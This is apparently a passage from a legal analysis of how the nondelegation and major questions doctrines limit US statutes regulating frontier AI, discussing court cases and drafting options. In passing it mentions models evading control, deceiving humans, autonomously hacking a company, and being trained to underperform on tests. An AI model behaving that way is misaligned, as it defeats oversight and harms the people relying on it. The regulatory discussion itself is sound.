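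The challengers argued that a law that raises revenue needs a fixed rate or a numerical limit as well as an intelligible principle. They did not ask the Court to replace the intelligible principle test itself. Kagan replied that the Court had refused to create a special rule for taxes in *J. W. Hampton* and again, unanimously, in 1989. She added that such a rule would threaten other laws, including the one that lets the Federal Reserve Board charge the regional Federal Reserve Banks enough to cover its expenses. She also thought a number would often achieve nothing. Under the challengers' rule, Congress could let the FCC collect any sum up to $5 trillion but could not give it a tightly worded instruction without a figure.

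Kagan then applied the usual test. She wrote that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum. If you asked a friend to order enough food for five people, 500 boxes of pizza would not be what you asked for. The statute also identifies the people the programs should serve and requires that the services they fund be affordable, essential to education, public health or public safety, and already in use by a substantial majority of residential customers. Kagan saw no problem with Congress calling universal service an "evolving" concept, because technology changes and the FCC must apply the same criteria to each new service.

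This part of the opinion is useful to anyone drafting a law about a fast-changing technology, because it lets Congress set the criteria and leave the agency to decide what meets them as products change.

#### Gorsuch's dissent

Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, considered the charge a tax. He found no case in which the Court had let an agency impose a domestic tax without Congress setting the rate, apart from a possible exception for property taxes with a fixed total. The contribution factor had risen from less than 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025 without any change in the statute. He accepted that shrinking revenue from phone calls explained part of the increase, but annual spending had also almost doubled since 1998 after inflation. Kagan objected to his starting year because some programs were only getting under way in 1998. Measured from 1999, spending rose from $7.4 billion to $8.4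 billion in constant dollars.

Gorsuch had a better argument about the criteria. The statute says that the FCC shall "consider" them, and the agency itself said in 1997 that a service need not meet every one. Kagan held that they are mandatory. Gorsuch accused her of rewriting the law to save it. She replied that courts should, where possible, read statutes to comply with the Constitution.

Their exchange explains why Gorsuch ended with "some optimism". The majority upheld the statute only after giving it firmer limits than the FCC had once recognized, which shows that an agency can win a nondelegation case and still end up with less discretion than it had before. The majority also declined to decide whether two other provisions, which let the agency fund "advanced" and "additional" services for schools, libraries and health care providers, would pass the test. Kagan reasonably explained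 that nobody had challenged those two separately.

### Thomas's position in the tariff case

Thomas joined both of Gorsuch's dissents, but his own dissent in the tariff case shows that they disagree about which powers Congress must keep. He argued that the nondelegation doctrine protects only core legislative power, meaning the power to make the rules under which the government may deprive people of life, liberty or property, and that Congress can delegate its other powers freely. He counted the power to set import duties among those other powers because people at the founding regarded foreign trade as a privilege, not a right. He therefore saw no nondelegation problem with the tariffs, even though the President claimed power to set them at any level for any length of time.

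Gorsuch would also relax the doctrine in foreign affairs, but mainly where the President has some constitutional power of his own, and the Constitution gives power over foreign commerce to Congress. Thomas's distinction would let Congress delegate power over sales of AI models abroad almost without limit. It would not loosen the limits on delegating power to license the training of models at home, because a developer that ignored the licence requirement could lose its property, or its staff could lose their liberty.

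### Delegating power to private bodies

A separate rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, applies when Congress gives a role to a private organization, as an AI law might with auditors or industry standard-setters. The doctrine limits the transfer of governmental power to people outside government, however much guidance they receive.

The leading case on delegating power to private companies is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A federal law let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. The Supreme Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because private companies would be regulating others whose interests often conflicted with their own. Congress responded with a law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a federal agency could approve, reject or change. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940),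 the Court upheld that arrangement because the boards worked under the agency's authority.

The FCC's fund is administered by a private nonprofit corporation owned by an association of phone companies. The corporation estimates the costs and revenues used to set the contribution factor, and Consumers' Research argued that it therefore in effect decided what everyone paid. Kagan disagreed, because the FCC appoints the corporation's board, approves its budget and writes the rules that determine how large the programs are. The corporation may not make policy and must ask the FCC about anything unclear, and anyone who objects to its decisions can have the FCC review them from scratch.

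The challengers also complained that the FCC was rubber-stamping the company's figures, since it almost never changed them. Kagan replied that the law does not depend on how often an agency rejects a private body's recommendations, as long as they cannot take effect without the agency's approval. She suggested that the FCC and the company might settle disagreements informally before the company submitted its figures. That is plausible, but an agency with few experts of its own could approve everything a private body sent it and still meet this test.

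The Fifth Circuit had instead held that the delegation to the FCC and the FCC's use of the company were unconstitutional in combination, even if each was lawful alone. Kagan rejected this because the doctrine that prevents agencies from legislating addresses a different problem from the one that prevents private bodies from governing.

Justice Jackson joined the opinion but doubted that a private nondelegation doctrine exists, since nothing in the Constitution's text seems to bar such delegations. Gorsuch did not reach the issue, but he noted that most of the company's directors represent groups with a financial stake in larger programs, which might violate the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee. Some outside groups had made that argument in their briefs, but the challengers and the appeals court had not taken it up. The argument therefore remains available against a private body whose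 members profit from its decisions.

### The votes for a revival

After *Gundy*, a stricter test seemed to have all or nearly all of the five votes it needs. Roberts, Thomas and Gorsuch had dissented, Alito was willing to reconsider the existing one, and later in 2019 Kavanaugh wrote that Gorsuch's analysis might deserve further consideration.

Six years later Roberts and Kavanaugh voted with Kagan. The challengers had accepted the existing test, so those votes do not prove that either justice would refuse to change it. Kavanaugh's concurrence is stronger evidence. He praised the test's "staying power" and suggested that it had lasted because nobody could agree on a workable replacement or because a stricter test might weaken the President. He also thought the end of *Chevron* deference and the rise of the major questions doctrine had eased many concerns about broad delegations. A Harvard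 Law Review comment, also titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls his retreat "especially striking" and links it to his concern for presidential power.

Kavanaugh left room for a stricter nondelegation test only for independent agencies, whose leaders the President could not fire at will. Delegations to these agencies troubled him, and he proposed that the Court either let the President fire their leaders or apply the stricter test. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the majority chose the first remedy and allowed President Trump to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. That removes most of Kavanaugh's reason for the second. Gorsuch, however, used his concurrence to urge the Court to enforce the nondelegation doctrine more firmly. Agencies still have their power to make rules, he wrote, and "now the President enjoys control over all those powers too"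 (quoted in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Justice Gorsuch charts the path to “return, all the way”*). Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees that broad delegations over emergencies and national security invite abuse but rejects Gorsuch's remedy.

On June 22, a week before *Slaughter*, the Court declined to hear a Georgia company's challenge to an EPA program that phases down planet-warming refrigerants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026). The EPA decides how much of these chemicals each company may produce or use, and the D.C. Circuit had upheld its method. The challengers had hired Paul Clement, E&E News' *Refrigerant case could defrost a long-dormant legal doctrine* reported. A year earlier he had appeared on the other side of the issue, defending the universal service fund. E&E News' *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb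 EPA climate authority* reported that, after the denial, the president of the group behind the challenge called the current doctrine "broken, possibly beyond repair".

A denial sets no precedent, but the Court needs only four votes to hear a case. Evidently, Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch either could not find a fourth vote or did not all want to take this case. Justices who want a stricter doctrine have good reason to wait if they expect to lose. To win, they would need two of Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett. Roberts is probably the most likely to side with them because he joined the *Gundy* dissent in full. Barrett has written less about the subject, but her objections to a clear-statement rule in the tariff case suggest she has little interest in limiting what Congress may delegate.

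### The major questions doctrine as a substitute

Gorsuch argued in *Gundy* that the Court still policed delegations, because when one doctrine stops working, "hydraulic pressures" shift its function to others. His main example was the major questions doctrine, which he considers only nominally a rule of interpretation and believes the Court uses to stop Congress from transferring legislative power. Both admirers and critics of the doctrine make this "new nondelegation" argument.

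A cautious judge has reason to prefer reading a statute narrowly to striking it down as an excessive delegation. A narrow reading blocks only the disputed use of the statute and lets the judge avoid defining legislative power. Striking the statute down takes the power away from every future administration and raises doubts about similar laws.

But the two doctrines apply to different statutes. The provision in the power plant case required the EPA to find the best system for reducing emissions while taking account of cost and energy needs. That is more guidance than the Court found sufficient in *Whitman*, yet the EPA lost because the power it claimed was so large. The major questions doctrine would not apply to an agency given almost no guidance on a minor subject. Justice Barrett, who treats the major questions doctrine as part of ordinary statutory interpretation, does not accept that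 its purpose is to enforce limits on delegation.

The major questions doctrine also fails as a substitute for the nondelegation doctrine when Congress delegates power expressly, which is the case that should worry its supporters most. Gorsuch wrote in *Consumers' Research* that if Congress "clearly and unmistakably" gives its power away, "[n]o canon of construction can bar the way." A law that expressly let an agency license frontier models on whatever terms it liked would satisfy the major questions doctrine. Only the nondelegation doctrine could then block the law, and under the present test a sentence or two about the law's purpose and limits might be enough to save it.

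## Writing an AI statute that would survive both tests

Plain wording gets a statute past the major questions doctrine, but it tends to be specific, and specific wording about AI goes out of date quickly. A broader law, such as one letting an agency take "appropriate action on dangerous AI", would last longer, but courts would have to guess whether Congress meant it to cover licensing or shutdown orders. Such a law would also give the agency so little guidance that it might fail even the present nondelegation test.

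The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, shows how easily specific text can leave a gap. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must result from the model giving non-public help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This definition doesn't seem to cover a model that helps a human hacker shut down a power grid. The draft is dated June 2. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Lutnick restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak that could have given attackers that kind of help.

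The best compromise is probably for Congress to specify the agency's powers and the harms it must prevent, and to leave the measurements to the agency. A power to license or suspend a model will mean much the same in ten years, but the tests for dangerous abilities may change every few months. *Consumers' Research* supports this approach, since the Court allowed the FCC to apply fixed criteria to changing services.

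### A licence with a stated risk standard

The older licensing laws begin with a prohibition. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it unlawful to "manufacture, produce, transfer, acquire, possess, use, import, or export" a reactor except under a licence. The drug law forbids anyone to introduce a new drug into interstate commerce unless an FDA approval is in effect. Congress explicitly required prior approval in both laws, so an AI law with a similar prohibition should satisfy even Justice Gorsuch's version of the major questions doctrine.

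The drug law gives its agency much more guidance than the nuclear law does. The nuclear regulator must refuse a reactor licence that it considers "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety, and it must find that the public will have "adequate protection". In 1968 a federal appeals court called this scheme "virtually unique in the degree to which broad responsibility is reposed" in the agency. The drug law lists the grounds for refusal, and since 1962 it has also required substantial evidence that a drug works. It defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, so a manufacturer has a fair idea of what it must prove.

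An AI law could follow the drug law's approach with wording like this:

> No person may release a frontier model without a licence. The Secretary shall grant a licence within 90 days unless the Secretary finds, using tests prescribed by rule, that the model would materially help a person without specialist training to kill more than 50 people.

This would easily pass the intelligible principle test, which the Court found satisfied by much less in the ozone case. It also has a reasonable chance under Gorsuch's test, because Congress has chosen the harm and the Secretary mainly has to determine whether the model would contribute to it. Gorsuch might object that "materially" leaves some policy to the Secretary, but he would probably object much more to a law that copied the nuclear standard and asked only for "adequate protection". He could distinguish the Atomic Energy Act because developers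 own their models, whereas until 1964 the government owned all the fissile material that reactors used and could set terms for its use.

The sample is weakest when the tests are inconclusive. The Secretary must grant the licence unless the tests show a danger, so a model that nobody knows how to evaluate would go on sale. The drug law puts the burden of proof on the applicant, so a drug with inconclusive trials stays off the market. Either rule is constitutional, but Congress should choose between them expressly, because the burden of proof may determine whether a new kind of model gets a licence.

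Congress could also borrow from the drug law as it stood in 1938, when an application normally took effect after 60 days unless the government objected. That would limit the damage from a slow agency, but it would also let a model through whenever the agency lacked the staff to review it in time.

Auditors under the U.S. House of Representatives draft would apply another standard, which asks whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths. The expected loss is

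1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths.

Someone must then decide whether faster medical research, or cheaper software, is worth 100 expected deaths. The current nondelegation test lets Congress leave that decision to an agency, but under Gorsuch's test it looks like a policy decision that Congress must make itself.

A licensing law also has to name each activity that Congress wants to cover. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the nuclear regulator could not license a private facility to store spent fuel away from any reactor. It relied partly on the major questions doctrine, even though the agency has express power to license nuclear materials. The Supreme Court reversed in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, but only because the challengers had no right to sue. A law that required a licence to "release" a model would invite a similar dispute over whether it also covered training a model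 or using one only internally.

Publishing a model's weights deserves its own clause because no later order can retrieve them. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's rulings have left the government a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models. Part of the difficulty is that regulation can also be challenged separately under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech.

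### A compute threshold that the agency can revise

A fixed compute threshold involves almost no delegation, but it slowly stops identifying the models Congress had in mind. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with

10²⁶ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations,

and a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover it.

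The U.S. House of Representatives draft has this problem because it fixes the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including any used for later fine-tuning. The director of Commerce's AI testing center can only recommend a new definition to Congress each year. If Congress wants the agency to be able to change the number, the statute has to say so, because the Court held in *Utility Air* that an agency cannot rewrite a number in a statute. Congress could write that permission in at least three ways.

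| Wording | Present nondelegation test | Gorsuch's test |
|---|---|---|
| "The Secretary may revise the threshold as appropriate." | Probably valid if the rest of the law states its purpose | Invalid |
| "The Secretary may set a threshold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ operations, considering the abilities of models and the cost to developers." | Valid | Doubtful |
| "Each January the Secretary shall determine the least computation with which anyone has trained a model able to perform the tasks in section 5. If that amount is between 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ operations, it becomes the threshold." | Valid | Probably valid |

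The numerical limits help the law survive review more than the criteria do. Under the first version, a court would have to consider how far the Secretary might lower the threshold. With a floor of 10²⁵, Congress has already decided how far the law can reach. Such limits also have precedent, since the tariff law upheld in *J. W. Hampton* let the President move duties by no more than 50%.

The second version is doubtful under Gorsuch's test because the Secretary still has to weigh safety against cost. The third requires only a factual finding, as when Congress let the Secretary of War decide whether the Brooklyn Bridge would obstruct ships. But it would cause the most problems in practice. One unusually efficient laboratory could lower the threshold for every developer, even if the others needed ten times as much computation to get the same abilities. The list of tasks in section 5 would also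 become outdated, and only Congress could change it.

The second version seems the best choice given the present Court. A cautious drafter could add a fallback clause that returns the threshold to 10²⁶ if a court strikes down the power to revise it.

### Why Congress cannot keep a veto over updates

Legislators who dislike giving an agency this power may want to let either the House or the Senate veto a new threshold on its own. Congress used to write such vetoes into statutes often, but the Supreme Court held them unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

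Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa. An immigration judge suspended his deportation because of the hardship it would cause, but the statute let either house of Congress overrule such decisions, and the House did so in 1975. The Court held the veto unconstitutional by seven votes to two. The House's vote changed Chadha's legal rights, so it was a legislative act, and the Constitution requires both houses to pass such an act and present it to the President. Two weeks later the Court affirmed rulings against vetoes over agency regulations, including one that needed the votes of both houses but bypassed the President.

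Justice White's dissent in *Chadha* anticipated the problem of drafting an AI statute. He counted nearly 200 statutes with legislative vetoes and thought that without them Congress would have to either write impossibly detailed laws or surrender policy to the agencies. He had a point, since a one-house veto would suit a compute threshold quite well. But including one would be risky, because the Court in *Chadha* struck out the veto and left the rest of the statute in force. If Congress relied on a veto to grant an agency broad power, the agency could keep that power after the veto was struck out.

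Congress still has lawful ways to supervise updates. It could require that both houses pass, and the President sign, a joint resolution approving a new threshold before it takes effect. That would satisfy every version of both doctrines, because Congress would be making the law itself. But if Congress failed to act, the old threshold would stay in place. Rules guaranteeing a quick vote in each house would reduce that risk.

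The Congressional Review Act of 1996 already lets Congress cancel new regulations by a resolution that can't be filibustered in the Senate. But the President can veto the resolution and will seldom want to overturn a rule from his own administration, so the procedure works mainly after the presidency changes party. The Act also bars an agency from reissuing a cancelled regulation in "substantially the same" form unless a new law authorizes it. A vote against one badly chosen threshold could therefore leave the agency unsure whether it may set another.

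An expiry date is also lawful, because Congress writes it into the original statute. The audit and transparency sections of the U.S. House draft would end three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Supporters of regulation will usually prefer a joint-resolution requirement, because it leaves the existing duties in force if Congress does not act, whereas an expiry date ends them.

### How quickly an agency could update its rules

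Even a well-drafted power to revise is of little use if each revision takes a year. According to Mark and Scher, the White House office that reviews regulations can ordinarily take up to 90 days over a proposed significant regulation. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 for a complicated rule, and the White House can take another 90 days over the final version. These steps add up to 210 to 240 days in a normal case, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. An agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more companies needs a separate approval. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268.

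One proposal is for Congress to exempt AI licensing from all the usual rulemaking procedures, including White House review and public comment. The case for exempting it from White House review is strong, and the President could grant that exemption alone, since an executive order created the requirement. Dropping public comment is riskier. In *Schechter*, the Court contrasted the poultry code with the work of the Federal Trade Commission, which had to give notice and hold hearings before it acted. Procedure can't replace an intelligible principle, but a law that grants broad power without requiring any procedure looks more like the one the Court struck down. Without comments, the agency would also find it harder to show that it had considered the important objections, and a court can set aside a rule as arbitrary if the agency failed to consider them.

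A better arrangement would let the agency issue an interim rule that takes effect immediately and take comments afterwards. The rule would expire after 180 days unless the agency adopted a final version. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), another presentation of the same research, describes the analysis as a starting point for future work, and the advice on exemptions probably needs that work most.

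### A power to stop deployment

The deployment ban most likely to survive would be narrow and temporary:

> If the Secretary finds in writing that continued access to a frontier model is likely to cause a catastrophic harm within 30 days, and that no less restrictive step would prevent it, the Secretary may order the developer to suspend access for up to 30 days. The developer may demand a hearing within five days. Only a court may extend the order.

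The express power to suspend access satisfies the major questions doctrine. The required findings satisfy the present nondelegation test because they indicate when the power should be used, whereas the hot oil law of 1933 gave the President no indication of when to act. Gorsuch should accept the statute too, since the power depends on facts that Congress has named. He might still ask how much a prediction about the next 30 days depends on fact and how much on the Secretary's tolerance for risk.

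That prediction is the clause's weak point, because officials will rarely be able to prove that a model is about to cause a disaster, and by the time they can, the disaster may have begun. A drafter could lower the standard from "likely" to "substantial risk", but the clause would then be harder to defend in court. The drug law has a comparable emergency power, which lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services suspend a drug immediately if it poses an "imminent hazard" to public health. The Secretary must decide personally and offer a prompt hearing. One Secretary used the power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug, but it has otherwise rarely been used.

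In the dispute over Fable, the sample would have required Lutnick to explain in writing what harm he expected. At a hearing within days, Anthropic could have replied that less capable models found the same software flaws. The government might still have won, but a judge would have had a record to review.

The House bill for a Homeland Security "kill switch" seems to have a looser trigger. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the Department could shut down systems it deems capable of causing "catastrophic harm", and the sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If capability alone were enough, the Department could probably shut down any frontier model it chose. The bill might still pass the present test, given the harm Congress named, but it would fail Gorsuch's unless it also required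 a particular emergency.

Apart from the two tests, a developer could claim that a sudden order denied it due process. Mark and Scher advise Congress to define what entitlement a developer has in its model and when that entitlement begins. For example, Congress could give a developer the right to a hearing once it has a licence, but not while its application is pending.

### Naming a target, as in the TikTok law

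Congress can reduce delegation further by naming the company it wants to regulate. The 2024 law on TikTok prohibited app stores and hosting companies from distributing any "foreign adversary controlled application", and gave TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, 270 days to sell it. The definition named both companies, so the President had no say in whether the law covered them.

The law also let the President add other applications. To qualify, an application had to have more than a million monthly users and let them share content. Its owner had to be based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, be at least 20% owned by people or companies from those countries, or be under their direction or control. The President had to determine that the application posed a significant threat to national security, give public notice, and send Congress a report at least 30 days in advance.

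This is a good model for a deployment ban on foreign AI systems. Congress settles the urgent case itself and gives the President criteria for identifying similar cases. Most of the criteria are facts a court can check. The threat determination involves more judgment, but even Gorsuch might allow it because the President has some foreign affairs power of his own. A domestic AI law would lack that advantage and need a more definite standard than "significant threat".

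Naming a target carries its own legal risk, because the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person without a trial. A federal appeals court rejected ByteDance's bill of attainder claim in December 2024 because it did not regard a forced sale as punishment, and the Supreme Court upheld the law against a First Amendment challenge the following month. A law that ordered one American developer to delete a model because of its past conduct would look more like punishment. It would also be of limited use, since the developer could release a successor under another name. The second half of the TikTok definition, which sets criteria instead of naming a company, is therefore the more useful part to copy.

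### Auditors and standards bodies

Congress may prefer to use private experts because they can hire engineers more easily than an agency can and revise their methods faster. The simplest way to do it is also the most dangerous:

> A frontier developer shall comply with current industry safety standards.

If an industry body rewrote its standard next year, developers' legal duties would change without any official approving the change. That comes close to the coal law struck down in *Carter Coal*. The AI statute would be much safer from legal challenge if it required compliance with an existing edition of the standard and let the Secretary adopt later editions by rule, with or without changes. However, this would delay the adoption of each improvement to the standard.

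The repair can be small, as a recent example from horse racing shows. A 2020 law let a private authority write the sport's safety and anti-doping rules, and the Federal Trade Commission could reject a rule only if it was inconsistent with the statute. The Fifth Circuit held this unconstitutional in November 2022. Within six weeks Congress amended the law to let the agency "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the new version. The Fifth Circuit accepted the change in 2024 but still objected to the authority's power to enforce the rules, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. A careful drafter of an AI statute would therefore give the government both final authority over the rules and the power to decide whether to prosecute.

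The U.S. House of Representatives draft mostly does this. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed auditor every six months. Each auditor proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The director of the testing center must approve them and confirm that the auditor is independent of the AI industry. The auditor recommends corrections, reports to the director, and can refer violations to the Attorney General, who decides whether to sue. A developer would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing an auditor access, but the draft lists no penalty for rejecting an auditor's advice.

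The draft's use of private auditors should survive a private nondelegation challenge under *Consumers' Research*, because the auditors only advise the government, which makes the decisions. Gorsuch's concern about private bodies that profit from their own decisions applies less here than it did to the phone subsidy fund, because the draft requires auditors to be independent to hold a licence. In practice, though, auditors have a commercial reason to be lenient because developers choose them. Two approved auditors could also judge the same model by different benchmarks.

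### Unclear powers in the Great American AI Act

The same draft contains broad phrases that a future administration could try to use for licensing. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the framework must explain how they decide whether to deploy a model. The Secretary of Commerce may issue regulations on "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for managing catastrophic risk. A Secretary might set a threshold that no framework may exceed and then treat releasing a model above it as a violation, which would amount to a deployment ban.

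A court would probably reject that reading under the major questions doctrine. Those sections of the U.S. House of Representatives draft do not expressly give the Secretary power to stop a release, and the phrase appears in a list that also covers the format of reports. Another provision bars any government from regulating an activity by using information about it that a company gives the testing center under the center's listed duties. Receiving audit reports is one of those duties, so a developer could argue that officials may not act on the audits. That interpretation would conflict with the provisions on referring violations to the Attorney General. Since *Loper Bright*, judges would have to resolve the conflict without deferring to the agency. Congress could avoid this by stating in the statute what the reports are for.

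The draft is clearer on state law. Congress itself would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, so no agency would need to claim that power.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent it to two committees. The bill's audit and reporting duties are much easier to defend than a licence, so the greatest legal risk is that an agency might later interpret them too broadly.

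Senator Josh Hawley's bill, described in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would go further on testing. The Department of Energy would have to set up a mandatory evaluation program within 90 days, and developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. According to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, the tests are meant partly to inform later standards and regulatory options. Gathering evidence before legislating involves little delegation, but it leaves the public unprotected if Congress then does nothing.

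### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill, introduced in September 2026, takes the opposite approach and has Congress impose the ban itself. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also prohibit systems that someone could easily modify to reach human-level performance. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

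The major questions doctrine is no obstacle to a prohibition that Congress states in the statute, however large its effects. The nondelegation doctrine poses little obstacle either, because Congress has made the main policy choice. Under both doctrines, a flat ban is therefore safer than a flexible licensing law, even though it is far more severe.

The bill's first difficulty is its list of "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them. The first is a capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the ability to deceive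 humans or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Reason objects that the bill would ban systems now in use, since its sponsors say today's models can already automate research and hack into computers. That is a policy objection, because Congress may ban existing products. The more serious legal objection is that a developer cannot tell how much faster research must go before a model has "greatly" accelerated it. Since the penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, a court could find the provision unconstitutionally vague. Gorsuch argued in *Gundy* that courts now use the vagueness doctrine to block some delegations that the nondelegation doctrine would otherwise address, because an unclear criminal law lets prosecutors decide what the crime is. If every leading model displays a listed trait, officials would in effect choose which developers to prosecute.

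Congress could fix much of this by replacing adverbs with measurements. For example, the law could cover a system that completes a specified set of research tasks in less than half the time experts need without it. Developers might then train models to do badly on those tasks, so the agency would need power to update the set by rule, within limits like those on a revisable threshold.

The bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Roll Call reports that developers would file plans with it before development and get its final approval before public deployment. That is an express licensing power, so the major questions doctrine should not block it. But the sponsors' summary mentions only "safe and secure" development. If the bill gives the Department no more definite standard, it would probably pass the current nondelegation test, where the nuclear law is the closest comparison,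 but fail Gorsuch's.

Advanced AI development would stop until the new Department had written its rules. Congress can make a law depend on officials finding a certain fact, but here the Department could prolong the pause indefinitely by not writing the rules, without finding that anything was dangerous. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline. It could end the pause after 18 months unless members voted to extend it, or let developers proceed under interim rules written into the statute.

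In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Reason points out that the September bill uses the term once without defining it. A short bill would depend almost entirely on that definition. It might forbid a developer to start a training run designed by an AI system unless a named employee had reviewed and approved the design. Courts could apply that rule without an agency, though developers could comply by having an employee routinely approve designs after a cursory review.

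## Whether the doctrines restrain executive power over AI or redirect it

Supporters argue that the two doctrines stop the executive branch from taking control of an industry without Congress's agreement. Critics answer that the doctrines mostly stop the government from acting at all. Some also argue that officials who cannot issue binding rules find less formal ways to get what they want.

### The case for leaving major decisions to Congress

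Justice Gorsuch ended his concurrence in the tariff case by defending slow lawmaking. He wrote that legislation draws on the judgment of many elected representatives, not just that of "one faction or man". In his view, debate restrains impulsive decisions, members have to compromise, and a law that won broad support tends to last long enough for people to plan around it.

The argument about stability is partly persuasive for AI. Developers spend billions of dollars on data centers that take years to build, and rules that the executive branch makes alone often don't last that long. President Biden's reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it. The Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule two days before most of it was due to take effect. The FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and both reversals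 followed a change of President.

Gorsuch's worry about "one man" is also realistic. A Commerce Secretary who could read a licensing power into a general trade statute would decide which frontier models Americans may use. The June export-control order, which took two models offline overnight, suggests how quickly that could happen.

The argument that Congress gives people more notice is less convincing. An agency making an ordinary regulation has to publish a draft and respond to important comments, whereas Congress can pass a bill almost as soon as it is introduced. The House passed its TikTok bill in March 2024, eight days after members introduced it. The argument is therefore much stronger against sudden orders than against regulations.

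### The case against

Justice Kagan's main objection is that the doctrines give policy decisions to judges. In her *West Virginia* dissent she accused the majority of making itself "the decisionmaker on climate policy", in place of Congress and the EPA. Dissenting in *Loper Bright* two years later, she asked, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" She expected courts to play a commanding role in answering that question.

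Defenders of the doctrines reply that a judge who rules against an agency decides only who must choose the policy, which is formally correct. But the ruling leaves the earlier rules in place unless Congress acts. For frontier models, that would mostly leave developers to decide what to release. Judges also have a lot of freedom over when this happens, because "major" has no settled definition.

Congress can take a long time to respond. After the Court struck down the FDA's tobacco rules in 2000, Congress took nine years to give the agency authority over tobacco. Modern language models have existed for only about that long, since they rest on a design that Google researchers published in 2017. But the tobacco law also supports Gorsuch's side, because the FDA now has a much firmer basis for regulating cigarettes than it had in the 1990s.

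Congress never granted the powers that agencies had claimed over evictions, workplace vaccination and student debt. Supporters of the doctrines can fairly say that Congress may not have wanted those policies, but its inaction is poor evidence either way, because a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto can stop a bill that has majority support. Congress can act quickly when its members agree, as when it fixed the horse-racing law in six weeks, but they are much further from agreeing about AI.

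How much a delay matters depends on the rule being delayed. If courts blocked a reporting duty and Congress enacted one three years later, the government would have lost three years of information. If they blocked a rule against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, a later statute could not get back weights published in the meantime. The case against the doctrines is strongest for harms that cannot be undone.

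### Two voluntary arrangements

In 2026 the Trump administration relied heavily on agreements with developers. Under the President's June executive order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of models still in development and decides which are "covered frontier models". The order envisages developers giving the government access to a covered model for 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government.

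According to Just Security, the administration originally planned on 90 days, and the shorter period reportedly helped win over skeptical companies. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance and does not invoke a statute. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order laid useful groundwork for an oversight system but failed to make the system mandatory. However, the President could not have made it mandatory without a statute.

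The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, is even shorter. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as one page long, with "four layers of controls and auditing". Outsiders would evaluate the models, and independent members of each company's board would supervise the work. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

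The Accord contained no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on December 3, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
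| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

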